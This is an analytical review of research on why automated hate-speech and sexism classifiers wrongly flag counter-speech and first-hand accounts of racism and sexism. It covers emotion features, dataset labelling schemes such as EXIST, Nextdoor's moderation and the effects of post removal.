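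The researchers published five examples of posts that the new model classified correctly and the old one did not. The old model had wrongly flagged a thank-you for some "sweetness on this brutal world" and a supporter's defence of a politician. The new model detected joy and optimism in the thank-you and no emotion in the defence. The other three were abusive posts that the old model had missed, and the new model detected at least one negative emotion in each. A simple positive-to-negative scale could have produced all five corrections, and none of the examples is an angry post that the old model had wrongly flagged.

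Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech*, added two more tasks, classifying a post as positive or negative and identifying whether any abuse in it targets an individual, a group or something else. F1 rose only from 0.790 to 0.795, but recall for hateful and offensive posts rose by three points. When recall rises much more than F1, precision has usually fallen, so the model may well have wrongly flagged more posts.

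Their reasoning also shows the risk for counter-speech. To explain why anger can help reveal offensive language, they give the example "I am sick and tired of this stupid situation". That sentence attacks nobody, and it is very close to "I'm sick of it" in the invented rebuke.

*AngryBERT* (2021) describes a similar model that learns emotion and target alongside hate. It outperformed earlier models on three datasets. Schäfer and Kistner had less success. They suspected that it matters whether the same posts have both emotion and hate labels, so they compared a separate emotion dataset with their own 1,000 tweets. The table gives F1 for each category.

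| Training data | Hateful | Offensive | Profane | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate labels only | .54 | .51 | .78 | .70 | .64 |
| Plus separate emotion dataset | .54 | .41 | .71 | .71 | .59 |
| Plus tweets with both labels | .57 | .45 | .73 | .72 | .62 |
| Plus both | .56 | .48 | .75 | .72 | .63 |

The model without emotion labels did best on average, and also when it only had to separate harmless tweets from the rest. Tweets with both labels mostly worked better than the separate dataset. But all of the losses were in the offensive and profane categories. On hateful and harmless tweets, which matter most for wrongly flagged counter-speech, tweets with both labels improved results by about two points. This gain could be chance, and 1,000 tweets is very little training data, so the idea probably deserves a larger test.

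### Emotion words and false positives

In *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Detection by Reducing the False Positive Rate*, Markov and Daelemans (2021) combined three classifiers by majority vote. Two were the neural networks BERT and RoBERTa. The third was a simple classifier that uses writing style, a list of hateful words and a dictionary that links words to emotions.

They tested the classifiers on Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people and on tweets labelled for offensive language. In each cell below, the first percentage is the false positive rate, and the second, calculated from the published averages, is the share of hateful or offensive posts caught.

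| Training and test data | BERT | RoBERTa | Emotion and style | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook only | 15.6 / 72 | 16.0 / 73 | 13.2 / 66 | 13.3 / 72 |
| Twitter only | 9.7 / 74 | 10.6 / 70 | 5.8 / 58 | 6.8 / 71 |
| Twitter, then Facebook | 16.8 / 54 | 9.5 / 46 | 14.0 / 48 | 11.4 / 49 |
| Facebook, then Twitter | 21.1 / 67 | 23.7 / 71 | 15.7 / 53 | 18.3 / 66 |

The emotion and style classifier makes few wrong flags largely because it flags fewer posts overall. The vote is more impressive because it reduced wrong flags while still catching almost as many offensive tweets as BERT. With training on Facebook and testing on Twitter, it cut BERT's false positive rate from 21.1% to 18.3%, or about 265 fewer wrong flags among 9,460 harmless tweets. The vote had a lower false positive rate than both BERT and RoBERTa in three of the four settings. The exception was the setting where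 RoBERTa's rate was already 9.5%.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to emotion, because Markov and Daelemans didn't test the emotion features on their own. The dictionary links "bad" to anger, disgust, fear and sadness, so that word can't do much to distinguish them. The classifier also replaces most words in part of its input with their part of speech, which may matter more. For example, "all conservatives are bad people" keeps "all", "be" and "bad" but loses "conservatives" and "people". This hides the names of groups, so it could make the classifier rely less on identity terms as a shortcut.

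There is also little reason to expect the emotion and style classifier to do better on counter-speech that repeats insults. On average, 79% of its wrong flags were on posts that used offensive words harmlessly, compared with about 69% for BERT and 70% for RoBERTa.

### Emotion in replies to hate

Emotion could also help a classifier to recognise counter-speech directly. *Pinpointing Fine-Grained Relationships between Hateful Tweets and Replies* (Albanyan and Blanco, 2022) uses 5,652 replies that people had posted under hateful tweets. Two students labelled them and agreed on 89% of the counter-speech labels. Only 20% of the replies opposed the tweet, and some of those were abusive themselves.

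Negative words were more common in counter-speech than in the other replies, whereas a classifier trained on hateful posts and random tweets learns to associate them with hate. However, counter-speech was also longer, and longer replies can contain more words of every kind. Most of the other replies just agreed with the tweet, and those that added further hate contained more negative words than those that didn't. So negative words seem to distinguish replies that argue or attack from replies that just agree, rather than counter-speech from hate.

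Albanyan and Blanco then trained BERT on a related task before training it on the replies. They tried seven kinds of task, including irony, offensive language, emotion and sentiment (whether a post is positive, neutral or negative). Emotion, with the four labels anger, joy, optimism and sadness, was the most useful for recognising counter-speech, raising BERT's F1 on it from 0.50 to 0.54. For BERTweet, a model already trained on millions of tweets, F1 on counter-speech rose from 0.58 to 0.60, and the overall score didn't change.

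Emotion outperformed sentiment, which is some evidence that specific emotions are more informative than polarity, although the test included only about 225 counter-speech replies. Showing BERT the hateful tweet with the reply had helped slightly more, raising F1 from 0.45 to 0.50.

### Describing posts with adjectives

Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built a classifier that describes a post with adjectives before deciding what kind of post it is. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck model, because all the information the classifier uses has to pass through concepts that people can read. It works in three steps:

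1. Social scientists choose well over a hundred adjectives, such as "outraged", "Islamophobic", "refuting" and "respectful".
2. For each adjective, the program asks a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, whether it describes the post. It records the probability that the answer begins with "yes".
3. A small network learns how much each adjective matters and uses the probabilities to choose a label.

The rebuke about Muslims should get high values for "outraged" and "refuting" and a low one for "Islamophobic". A moderator could use those values to see why the classifier passed or flagged the comment.

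The most relevant test used Reddit replies labelled as hate, counter-speech or neutral. A simple classifier had an average F1 of 0.43 when it used the words of the reply and 0.58 when it used the adjectives. The full model also reached 0.58. Neural networks trained on the same data scored 0.52 to 0.57, and random guessing scored 0.35. An earlier study reached 0.61, so using the adjectives is not the most accurate method on this dataset, but they preserve most of the information needed to classify the replies.

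The adjectives that mattered most for counter-speech included "questioning" and "differentiating", but also "rough" and "mockingly". A second version of the model, which the researchers pushed to choose more distinctive adjectives, relied on "refuting", "worried", "sarcastic" and "condescending". A harsh tone didn't rule out counter-speech. Most of these words describe what the writer is doing rather than an emotion, and that may be more useful information.

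The labels in this dataset are questionable. For example, one reply labelled as counter-speech, "Birds eat fish. Fish don't eat birds", answers a question about animals. The model may have partly learned to recognise disagreement of any kind.

Giving a classifier the whole conversation can cause errors as well as prevent them. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also noticed that Llama sometimes described the wrong text. It called one reply "sexist" because of the comment above it, although the prompt was only about the reply. That reply was hateful anyway, but the same mistake could make someone who answers a racist look racist.

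### What the emotion is aimed at

Perhaps a positive-to-negative scale misleads classifiers, while knowing which emotion a writer feels, and towards whom, would help them. The three invented posts about Muslims show what each piece of information would add:

| Post | Polarity | Main emotion | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Negative | Disgust | Muslims |
| The rebuke | Negative | Disgust | The insult |
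| The bus passenger's account | Negative | Sadness | What happened |

A classifier that is given the emotion in a post can distinguish the passenger from the attacker. To distinguish a rebuke from an attack when both express disgust, it also needs information about the target of that disgust.

Schäfer and Kistner's counts and the comparison of emotion with sentiment in replies provide moderate evidence that specific emotions are more informative than polarity. There is almost no direct evidence on whether it helps to know what the emotion is about. *AngryBERT* and the model by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues learn to predict emotion and target separately, and the target is whoever the abuse is aimed at. Neither learns from examples labelled with what the writer is angry or disgusted about. Adjectives like "Islamophobic" come closer, because they combine an attitude with its object. Labadie-Tamayo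 and colleagues tested how much each adjective matters by shuffling its values among YouTube comments, some of them counter-speech. On average, F1 fell by only about 0.004. Other adjectives with similar meanings may have made up for the loss, so the test doesn't show how much adjectives of this kind contribute together.

Developers would also need reliable emotion labels. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), a study of machine-written replies to hate, warns that the choice of emotion classifier can change the results considerably, and that labels such as "love" and "joy" may be artefacts of the classifier. It would be even harder to label automatically what an emotion is directed at. To tell that the writer of the rebuke is disgusted by the insult and not by Muslims, a program has to recognise that the writer is mentioning the insult in order to condemn it, and a program that could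 do this reliably would have little need for a label identifying the disgust.

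## Reports and criticism of sexism in labelled datasets

Some datasets give one label to sexist abuse, women's reports of it and criticism of it. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will still flag the reports and counter-speech. For example, a woman tweeted in French that she had dozed off on the metro and woken to find the hand of the man next to her on her leg. Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020), in *He said “who’s gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?”*, classed her tweet as a report of sexism and argued that sites should not moderate such reports. The organisers of EXIST, a yearly competition for programs that detect sexism, later gave annotators the same tweet as an example, and their scheme labels it "YES", the same label it gives a sexist insult.

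Sexism is broader than hate speech because it includes jokes and compliments that rest on stereotypes. But anyone who labels posts for sexism or hate speech has to decide how to label posts that describe it or object to it.

### Reports in French tweets

The question in the title of Chiril and colleagues' paper is one that a man might ask a woman before a research conference. He is being sexist, but she isn't when she repeats it. The researchers sorted tweets with sexist content into three classes:

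- Direct tweets address a woman or women, as in "You're a woman I'll never agree with you about football".
- Descriptive tweets talk about women without addressing them. One argues that women love cleaning, so the mayor of Paris should clean the streets herself.
- Reporting tweets describe a sexist experience or denounce sexist behaviour. In one, a woman's boss asks who will cook for her husband while she is away.

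Chiril and colleagues consider only the direct and descriptive tweets "really sexist". They argue that people who report a statement don't commit themselves to its truth, and often convey disapproval of it. Their distinction resembles the one between use and mention, but is broader because people can report acts as well as words. The woman on the metro doesn't repeat anything the man said, so a prompt about quoted hate might not help a model classify her tweet.

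The tweets date from October 2017 to May 2018, when many French women were posting accounts of harassment under #balancetonporc ("squeal on your pig"). The researchers searched for such hashtags, insults, the names of politicians, and words like "woman" and "pregnant". Five master's students labelled the tweets. On 1,000 tweets that all five labelled, their average agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

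| Label | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No sexist content | 7,787 | 65.8% |
| Reporting | 3,222 | 27.2% |
| Descriptive | 780 | 6.6% |
| Direct | 45 | 0.4% |

Reports outnumber sexist tweets by almost four to one. The hashtags must account for much of this, so the ratio on Twitter as a whole was probably lower. Still, a site that removed everything with "sexist content" from this collection would delete 3,222 reports along with 825 sexist tweets.

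#### What the models learned

Chiril and colleagues trained versions of BERT on two tasks. The two-class task was to separate tweets with sexist content, including reports of sexism, from all others. The best model found 72% of the 851 test tweets with sexist content, or about 612. Only 188 of the 851 were themselves sexist, so at least about 424 of the tweets it found were reports.

In the three-class task, reports had their own label:

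| Label | Test tweets | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sexist content | 1,532 | 84% | 86% |
| Reporting | 663 | 70% | 63% |
| Sexist (direct or descriptive) | 188 | 39% | 53% |

These figures imply that the model classified about 139 tweets as sexist and was right about 74 of them, so it misclassified at most 65 reports as sexist, about one in ten. Giving reports their own label greatly reduced the number of reports a site would remove, but the model also missed most of the sexist tweets. Chiril and colleagues think this may be due to a shortage of examples, as the training set had only 637 sexist tweets.

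They also tried a cascade, in which one model detects sexist content and another then identifies the reports. This raised the average F1 over the three classes from 0.66 to 0.72.

Some of the models received extra information about each tweet, such as its length, its reporting verbs and how many positive, negative and emotional words it contained. Adding all of it raised the average F1 on the three-class task from 0.57 to 0.59. The researchers then replaced words for public places, such as "metro", "street" and "office", with a single location marker, and F1 rose to 0.66. People who report harassment often mention where it happened, so location seems to be a more useful clue than emotion for this task. Location may also be a shortcut, because a woman can describe an insult without naming a place.

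The models often misclassified reports that had no reporting verb or quotation marks. One such tweet gives a politician's name, a colon, and his remark that Ségolène Royal, a former presidential candidate, reminded him of his cleaning lady. The models also made errors on tweets that denounced sexism ironically and on sexist jokes that relied on metaphor.

### How EXIST labels reports and criticism

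*Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) describes an identification task, in which a program decides whether a tweet is sexist. In the intention task, the program labels each sexist tweet as direct if the writer is being sexist, reported if the writer is describing a sexist event, or judgemental if the writer is condemning sexism.

The official definition for the identification task counts reports and criticism of sexism as positive. Annotators had to answer "YES" if a tweet "is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticizes a sexist behavior". One example of a judgemental tweet is a complaint that women still earn 25% less than men. It contains no insult and quotes nobody, but classifying it as negative counts as an error.

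The instructions for "NO", by contrast, covered tweets that do "not prejudice, underestimate or discriminate women", which also describes the tweet by the woman on the metro. An annotator who read only that line could reasonably have answered "NO" for it. The examples are not entirely consistent either. In one "NO" example, the writer tells people who use the word "feminazi" that they will be left alone, which looks like criticism of sexist behaviour and so should be a "YES".

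Six online workers, chosen for a balance of gender and age, judged each of about 10,000 English and Spanish tweets. The organisers had found the tweets partly by searching for hashtags that people use to report sexism and for phrases from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where women describe their experiences. The collection therefore probably contained many first-hand accounts of sexism.

EXIST had defined sexism this way before it introduced the intention task. Its 2022 task included reports and descriptions of sexist events, according to ODESIA, a leaderboard for language programs hosted by the Spanish university UNED.

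#### Why the organisers count reports

Plaza and colleagues explain that women often use social networks to report and criticise sexism, and that the intention task is meant to separate these messages from those that undermine women. The design makes sense for research because someone studying how often women face sexism, at work for example, needs testimony as well as abuse. They can collect all messages about sexism and then sort them by intention.

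The competition's website, UNED's *Why EXIST?* (2025), lists possible uses that include estimating how common sexist situations are, but also tools that "raise alarms or automatically remove such content". A platform that trained a classifier on the identification task and removed every post it labelled "YES" would delete the metro tweet and the complaint about pay.

The platform could avoid this by removing only tweets that a second model labels as direct. However, the competition's scoring system doesn't reward models for doing this well. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) treats confusing a sexist tweet with a non-sexist one as a worse error than confusing two intentions. Labelling the metro tweet "direct" is therefore a smaller error than labelling it "not sexist". On a platform, "direct" would be the worse error, because it would get the woman's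 post removed, while "not sexist" would leave it up.

Raising the threshold might not help either. EXIST also rewards programs for predicting what share of the annotators chose each label. All six annotators might agree that the metro tweet describes a sexist situation, while only three see sexism in a patronising compliment. A program that predicted these shares accurately would score the tweet at 1 and the compliment at 0.5, so as the threshold rose, it would stop flagging the compliment before the tweet.

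#### How teams use the labels

At EXIST 2025, 117 teams entered the identification task for tweets and 105 entered the intention task, so most tried to separate the three intentions. It is harder to keep using the official definition of "sexist". Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues (2025), in *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*, adapted the classifier that describes posts with adjectives. They asked an OpenAI model for adjectives that would help decide "whether or not a given tweet is sexist" and gave it one example of each answer. The prompt didn't mention that "sexist" includes reports and criticism. Together, their prompts for all the tasks did produce adjectives such as "recounting" and "denouncing", so a moderator who looked at the values for those adjectives might still notice that a flagged tweet was testimony.

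Plaza and colleagues report that another team tested three small language models on all the tasks. On the more complex tasks, all three tended to label posts as sexist too often. Such models could flag posts unrelated to sexism along with testimony about sexism.

The website's examples show a similar problem with the labels for types of sexism. One category is for texts that discredit feminism, deny inequality or present men as victims. UNED's example is a Spanish tweet by someone whose mother and sister mock them for defending everyone's rights and have just called them a "feminazi". The insult fits the category, but the tweet is complaining about it.

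For memes and videos, the intention task has no label for reports. According to the website, this is because reports hardly occur in memes. People do report sexism on video, though, and a woman who describes on TikTok what happened to her, without condemning it, fits neither "direct" nor "judgemental". The 2026 edition, described on CLEF's *EXIST* page, again uses memes and videos and adds measurements such as heart rate and eye movements from people viewing them. Those measurements may show that a video upset someone, but they may not distinguish testimony from abuse, because testimony can be just as upsetting.

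### Datasets that label reports as harmless

EXIST's broad definition is one of many. *Divided by discipline?* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024) reviewed 48 studies that measure online sexism or misogyny and found no agreed definition of either. Researchers often adapt the definition to their own aims.

*Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice to EXIST and treats counter-speech and reported sexism as kinds of non-sexist content. Its dataset, FineMuSe, contains 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, YouTube Shorts and BitChute, a site with little moderation. One speaker in the reported category says that a man began to isolate her, and that she lost her friends because she "had become a housewife".

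Six annotators with experience of abusive language worked in two teams of three. They agreed well on whether a video was sexist (kappa 0.67 to 0.85), but much less on which non-sexist videos were counter-speech (0.38 to 0.55) or reports of sexism (0.09 to 0.46). Many stories probably both report and criticise sexism, and kappa can also be low because a category is rare. This disagreement matters little for moderation because videos with either label are left up.

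The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly classified 86% of the TikTok and BitChute videos and 84% of the YouTube videos when it received images as well as text. Newer models may do better. De Grazia and colleagues tested finer distinctions only among the sexist videos, so they give no error rate for testimony or counter-speech.

Their other figures suggest that wrong flags were common. Claude made about 57 errors on the 400 TikTok and BitChute videos but missed fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 194 sexist ones. Unless many of its answers were unreadable, most of the errors were harmless videos that it called sexist, nearly a quarter of all the harmless ones. It made these mistakes without training on EXIST's labels, though it could have learned a similarly broad idea of sexism elsewhere.

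#### Posts that all the best systems got wrong

*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023), another competition, also defined sexist content narrowly, as abuse directed at women because of their gender, alone or together with another characteristic such as race. This leaves out reports and criticism of sexism. Three trained women labelled each of 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a site popular with the far right, and experts settled disagreements.

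The ten best systems all gave the wrong answer for 162 of the 4,000 test comments. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of these:

| Finding | Comments |
|---|---|
| Systems missed sexism | 52 |
| Systems flagged a harmless comment | 24 |
| Annotators had chosen the wrong label | 24 |

Kirk and colleagues list counter-speech as one of the common patterns among the 24 wrong flags, but don't count how many fit it. In their example, which begins "It's fucked up how women aren't allowed to even be neutral", the writer complains that women have to entertain men to avoid being attacked. The writer is angry, swears and mentions women, but doesn't quote an insult, so a failure to recognise quotation can't explain the mistake. The classifier could have flagged the example because it has hostile words near the name of a group.

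The annotators' errors mostly came instead from difficulty distinguishing remarks about one woman from remarks about women in general. For example, they wrongly labelled "This woman is just stupid" as sexist. Kirk and colleagues consider nine of the 24 cases possible grey areas that might deserve another label if more context were available. They warn that label errors are probably more common among these difficult comments than in the whole dataset.

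The inspection covers only comments on which the systems disagreed with the label. If annotators had mistaken a complaint about sexism for sexism and the systems had flagged it too, the systems' answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have inspected the comment. The 24 cases therefore can't show how often annotators mislabel counter-speech. To find out, someone would have to recheck comments that both the annotators and the systems called sexist.

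### One tweet under several labelling schemes

The table shows the label the metro tweet gets under each scheme and whether a program would be right to flag it as sexist. The last two rows apply the datasets' definitions, because neither dataset uses this tweet as an example.

| Scheme | Label | Is a flag correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Chiril and colleagues, two classes | Sexist content | Yes |
| Chiril and colleagues, three classes | Reporting | No |
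| EXIST, identification | YES | Yes |
| EXIST, intention | Reported | No, if only direct tweets count as sexist |
| Kirk and colleagues | Not sexist | No |
| De Grazia and colleagues | Non-sexist, reported sexism | No |

The tweet doesn't insult women or quote anyone, and its wording is mild apart from the "pig" in the hashtag. The woman says only that she felt "something weird". If a classifier trained on EXIST's identification task flagged the tweet, the label would explain the flag much better than negative emotion, identity terms or quoted abuse would. If a classifier trained on Kirk and colleagues' data flagged it, the flag would be a mistake and would need another explanation.

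If a developer merged the two datasets to get more training examples, the classifier would be trained on some reports labelled sexist and others labelled non-sexist. Before merging, the developer could use EXIST's intention labels to relabel reported and judgemental tweets as non-sexist. The 2022 data has no intention labels, so someone would have to reread its tweets to do the same.

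## Testimony about racism on a neighbourhood platform

When people on a social network for neighbours write about being targets of racism, moderation algorithms and other users flag their posts disproportionately often, according to *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (2024). The study tested five widely used algorithms from major online platforms, including recent large language models. *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the same subject, compares accounts of racial discrimination with complaints unrelated to race. Both kinds of post are negative, so negative emotion cannot fully explain why algorithms and people treat them differently.

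### Two kinds of unpleasant post

Lee had access to millions of posts from American neighbourhoods and found that both algorithms and humans censored accounts of discrimination more than "negative race-neutral" accounts. Two invented posts show what such a comparison holds steady:

- "A neighbour called the police on my son because he was a Black kid waiting outside a house. I'm furious and he's scared to go out."
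- "A neighbour's dog bit my son while he was waiting outside a house. I'm furious and he's scared to go out."

Both writers are angry, both sons are afraid, and each post blames a neighbour. A classifier that responded only to negative emotion would give the two posts about the same score. If a classifier flags the post about the police more often, the likely causes are the word "Black" and the accusation of racism. In real posts, the writer may also have repeated a slur.

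Real posts don't come in matched pairs, though, and people may be angrier about racism than about a dog bite. Schäfer and Kistner also found that some negative emotions occur with hate more often than others. If accounts of discrimination contain more disgust and other complaints contain more worry, emotion could still explain part of the gap. So the comparison is strong evidence against emotional polarity as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence against emotion in general.

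It also can't show whether negative emotion raises the scores of both kinds of post equally. Someone who wanted to know that would need pleasant posts as well:

| | About race | Not about race |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | "A neighbour called the police on my son because he's Black." | "A neighbour's dog bit my son." |
| Pleasant | "The new Black-owned bakery gave my son a free cake." | "The new bakery gave my son a free cake." |

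Lee compares the two unpleasant posts. Comparing the police post with the bakery post about race would show how much unpleasantness affects flagging when a post is already about race. If the program flagged the police post often and the other three hardly at all, the combination of race and unpleasantness would be causing the flags. Perspective's 2020 results on HateCheck followed that pattern.

The algorithms flagged the posts as toxic, a broader category than hate speech. But a mother who reports that someone called the police on her son isn't being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable to anyone, unless one thinks her accusation is itself unreasonable.

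The researchers ran the algorithms on posts from one kind of platform in one country, so the results show what those algorithms would do with such posts, but not how many posts any company has removed. A company may choose its own threshold, or have a person review a flagged post and decide to leave it up.

### Why neighbours flag accounts of racism

Human users can tell an account of racism from a racist attack, at least when the account is as plain as the one about the police. Their flags therefore need a different explanation from those of a program that confuses use with mention. They may understand the post but not believe it. *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial* (Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people often labelled Black Americans who reported discrimination as complainers or troublemakers, and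 adds that white Americans often underestimate how common anti-Black bias is. On a neighbourhood site, readers may also know the person accused, or feel that the accusation covers everyone on the street.

The rules may also give people a reason to object to posts. Reports about Nextdoor, a large social network for neighbours, illustrate this. Nextdoor relies on unpaid moderators called leads, who live in the area and vote on whether to remove posts that other users have flagged. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, several users told reporters that leads had removed what they wrote about race. The cases below come from BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Says It Supports Black Lives Matter*.

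| User | What they wrote | Rule cited |
|---|---|---|
| Viviene Huston, Atlanta | A request that neighbours learn why people were protesting, with an offer of links for donations | Posts must be local, no soliciting donations, no using the site "as a soapbox" |
| Dylan Hailey, Alamo, California | "#BlackLivesMatter" | "Be helpful, not hurtful" |
| Deleana Seymour, Oakland | A comment to "racists on Nextdoor" | Keep conversations "civil and respectful" |

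Hailey's comment has no hostile tone that could explain its removal. The leads in his area also took down other comments with the phrase, including at least one sympathetic to the police. They seem to have been removing comments because of their topic, perhaps to stop a quarrel, and the rule about being hurtful was vague enough to allow this.

Huston's case is less clear-cut. Her post included donation links, so the rule against soliciting arguably applied. But she pointed out that her neighbours had been asking for Covid donations for weeks, and that the protests in Atlanta were local news. Seymour's comment was rude by most people's standards, but it was not hate speech. She told the people she was addressing that they were "showing your 'panties' more than usual", and Nextdoor suspended her for 48 hours.

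These are anecdotes from people who felt wronged, so they can't show how often leads did this. The posts are political statements or counter-speech, and none is a first-hand account of discrimination. The anecdotes are useful because they include the leads' reasons, none of which was that the post attacked a racial group. People can flag a post because it is off topic or because it upsets them, and a classifier later trained on those flags can't distinguish these reasons.

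Nextdoor told BuzzFeed News that members could report removals they thought were mistaken, and it restored Huston's post the same day. Dozens of neighbours then wrote to thank her. By March 2021, the company had improved its AI systems for identifying racism, removed some features and offered unconscious bias training to leads, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *NextDoor Promised Changes To Make Its App Less Discriminatory* (2021). In April, Nextdoor (2021) announced a notification meant to prevent discriminatory language, along with tips for talking about race.

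It's hard to know whether the new software helped people who write about discrimination. Software that is better at finding racist posts could flag less testimony about racism, or it could flag more because the two share so much vocabulary. In its announcement, Nextdoor also kept the standard that the leads had used against Seymour, asking people to talk about racial justice in a "civil, respectful way". Neighbours tend to disagree about whether an accusation of racism can ever be civil.

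#### How human flags reach the programs

A platform that trained a classifier on the posts its users reported would train it to label accounts of racism as toxic. The training data would resemble the sexism datasets that give women's accounts of sexism the same label as sexist abuse, except that nobody would have chosen the label deliberately. The classifier's developers might then test it against more user reports and find it accurate.

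*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) examines a broader form of this problem. It uses a large set of American judgments to study whether gender, racial and sexual orientation groups differ in what they want a site to remove, then simulates how the mix of people judging affects what each group encounters. The study doesn't copy any real platform's system, because companies rarely disclose who their moderators are or how much weight user reports carry. It argues that differences in the judges' standards will shape the outcome, "whatever algorithmic or institutional machinery is layered on top". If so, replacing leads with a program trained on their decisions would change little.

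Users can also trigger an automated system without supplying any labels. Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, describe how a crowd can respond to a post about experiencing racism by flagging it, downvoting it and trolling in the comments. The burst of activity may then cause the system to send the post for review. In that case the review would have little to do with the post's wording, and a better text classifier wouldn't prevent it.

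### How removal affects people who see it

Removing a post can also harm the people who see it removed. In a follow-up experiment, *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* found that witnessing the suppression of such a post made Black Americans view the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. Lee similarly found that third-party viewers felt more alienated from the community and the platform. A false positive rate counts a wrongly removed post once, however many people saw it disappear. The experiment's findings apply to removals that people notice, and many presumably go unnoticed. An appeal may restore a post, but neighbours who saw it removed may never learn that it came back.

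Sanchez, Lee and colleagues studied a milder response, in which the post stays up but someone disputes it. Each participant read a real post about racial discrimination against the writer or the writer's spouse or child, with one comment below it. In one version, the commenter denied that it was racism and wrote, "Maybe they were just looking out for the neighborhood's safety". In the other, the commenter took the writer's side and wrote, "That's not how people should look out for the neighborhood's safety". Both commenters began by saying sorry.

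The table shows how much lower the ratings were after the denial. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How supportive the comment was | −1.60 | −1.63 | −0.61 |
| Sympathy and fairness towards the writer | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Value of such posts on social media | not measured | −0.19 | −0.17 |

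Participants recognised that the denial was unsupportive, but it still seems to have influenced them. They were less sympathetic to the writer and thought social media a less suitable place for such posts. They also judged the person accused in the post to be less racist, though Sanchez and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

The effects on attitudes are small. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about 58% of the people who saw the supportive comment would give a higher rating than the average person who saw the denial, where 50% would mean no effect. But the differences went the same way in every experiment, and the third was preregistered, meaning the researchers had committed to a plan beforehand. When participants wrote their own comment, the odds that it denied the racism were about two and a half times as high if they had seen someone else deny it.

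Sanchez and colleagues compared denial with support and, in the third experiment, with a blunter denial that left out the apology. No group saw the account without a comment, so one can't tell whether denial made people less sympathetic or support made them more so. Either way, one neighbour's comment affects how others see the account. It seems plausible that people who come to think such posts don't belong on social media will also be more willing to report them, but the experiments didn't measure flagging.

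#### What the writers lose

People write these posts for several reasons, and removing a post defeats most of them. Some want others to know what happened. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of Christian Cooper, whose post about being racially profiled while birdwatching in Central Park drew national attention in 2020. According to research they cite, writing about a stressful experience can also improve a person's health and mood, but only if the audience seems to understand. Emailing the writer that the post broke a community guideline conveys nearly the opposite of understanding.

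Others are looking for help. Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025), in *I'm so sick and tired of this*, analysed 874 posts from r/racism, a Reddit forum where people describe encounters with racism. They sorted the posts into nine types by how close the narrator was to the victim and to the perpetrator. In a substantial share of the posts, the racism came from the narrator's own social circle. Someone whose friends or relatives made the racist remark may have few people nearby to ask for advice, which would help explain why they turn to strangers. Yang and colleagues conclude that people urgently need anti-racist resources offline, so a platform could point them to some instead of deleting their posts.

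Many of the narrators were bystanders, sometimes to racism against people they didn't know. A classifier that recognises testimony only when it begins with "As a Black woman" will miss theirs. The study's title is also a problem for a classifier, because "I'm so sick and tired of this" is almost the same as the sentence that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used to explain why anger can reveal offensive language.

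Gunturi and colleagues cite a finding that about 43% of regular Black social media users feel anxious about discussing race in public online. Some of them keep their experiences of racism private for fear of harassment or disbelief, and the platforms' policies add to the pressure to stay silent. Posts that nobody writes don't appear in any dataset, so a classifier's measured error rate could fall if the people with the most to complain about are the ones who stop posting.

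### Rewording the guidelines

The most encouraging result in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* is that reframing a platform's guidelines reduced how often people across the political spectrum silenced accounts of racism. If people flagged these posts only because of fixed political views, new wording shouldn't have made much difference, so at least some of the flags must depend on what users think the rules are for.

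Under Nextdoor's rule "be helpful, not hurtful", a reader who feels hurt by an accusation of racism against their street might report the post and sincerely believe that they are following the rule. One possible remedy is a guideline that asks readers to think about the person who had the experience before deciding that the post is hurtful. Lee calls this general kind of remedy an empathy intervention.

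Clearer instructions also reduced GPT-4's wrong flags in Gligorić and colleagues' experiment. Given this parallel, researchers could easily test whether a language model flags fewer accounts of racism when given the reframed guideline. This wouldn't work with older classifiers, which score text without taking instructions.

Before adopting new wording, an operator would want to know that people still reported real abuse at the same rate. The wording would probably have to appear when someone clicks "report", because few people reread a site's guidelines.

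### Distinguishing racist remarks from accounts of them

Another remedy is to train a classifier directly on testimony. Gunturi and colleagues collected 2,000 racial microaggressions against Black people, which they call "acts", and 1,264 accounts of experiencing them, which they call "recalls". A microaggression is a subtle and often unintentional expression of racism, such as "You're too pretty for a Black girl". Many microaggressions would not meet the HateCheck definition of hate speech. This makes the task harder in one way, because they may contain no slur or threat.

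Gunturi and colleagues trained several neural networks on the collection, and the best distinguished acts from recalls with 95.4% accuracy. It made about 19 mistakes on a test set of 420 posts, half of each kind. Simpler classifiers that relied on words and short phrases did less well. At least in this collection, the wording of a post usually contains enough information to separate testimony from the racism it describes, so the difficulty that existing services have is not inevitable. They point out that services like Perspective produce a toxicity score and were never designed to make this distinction.

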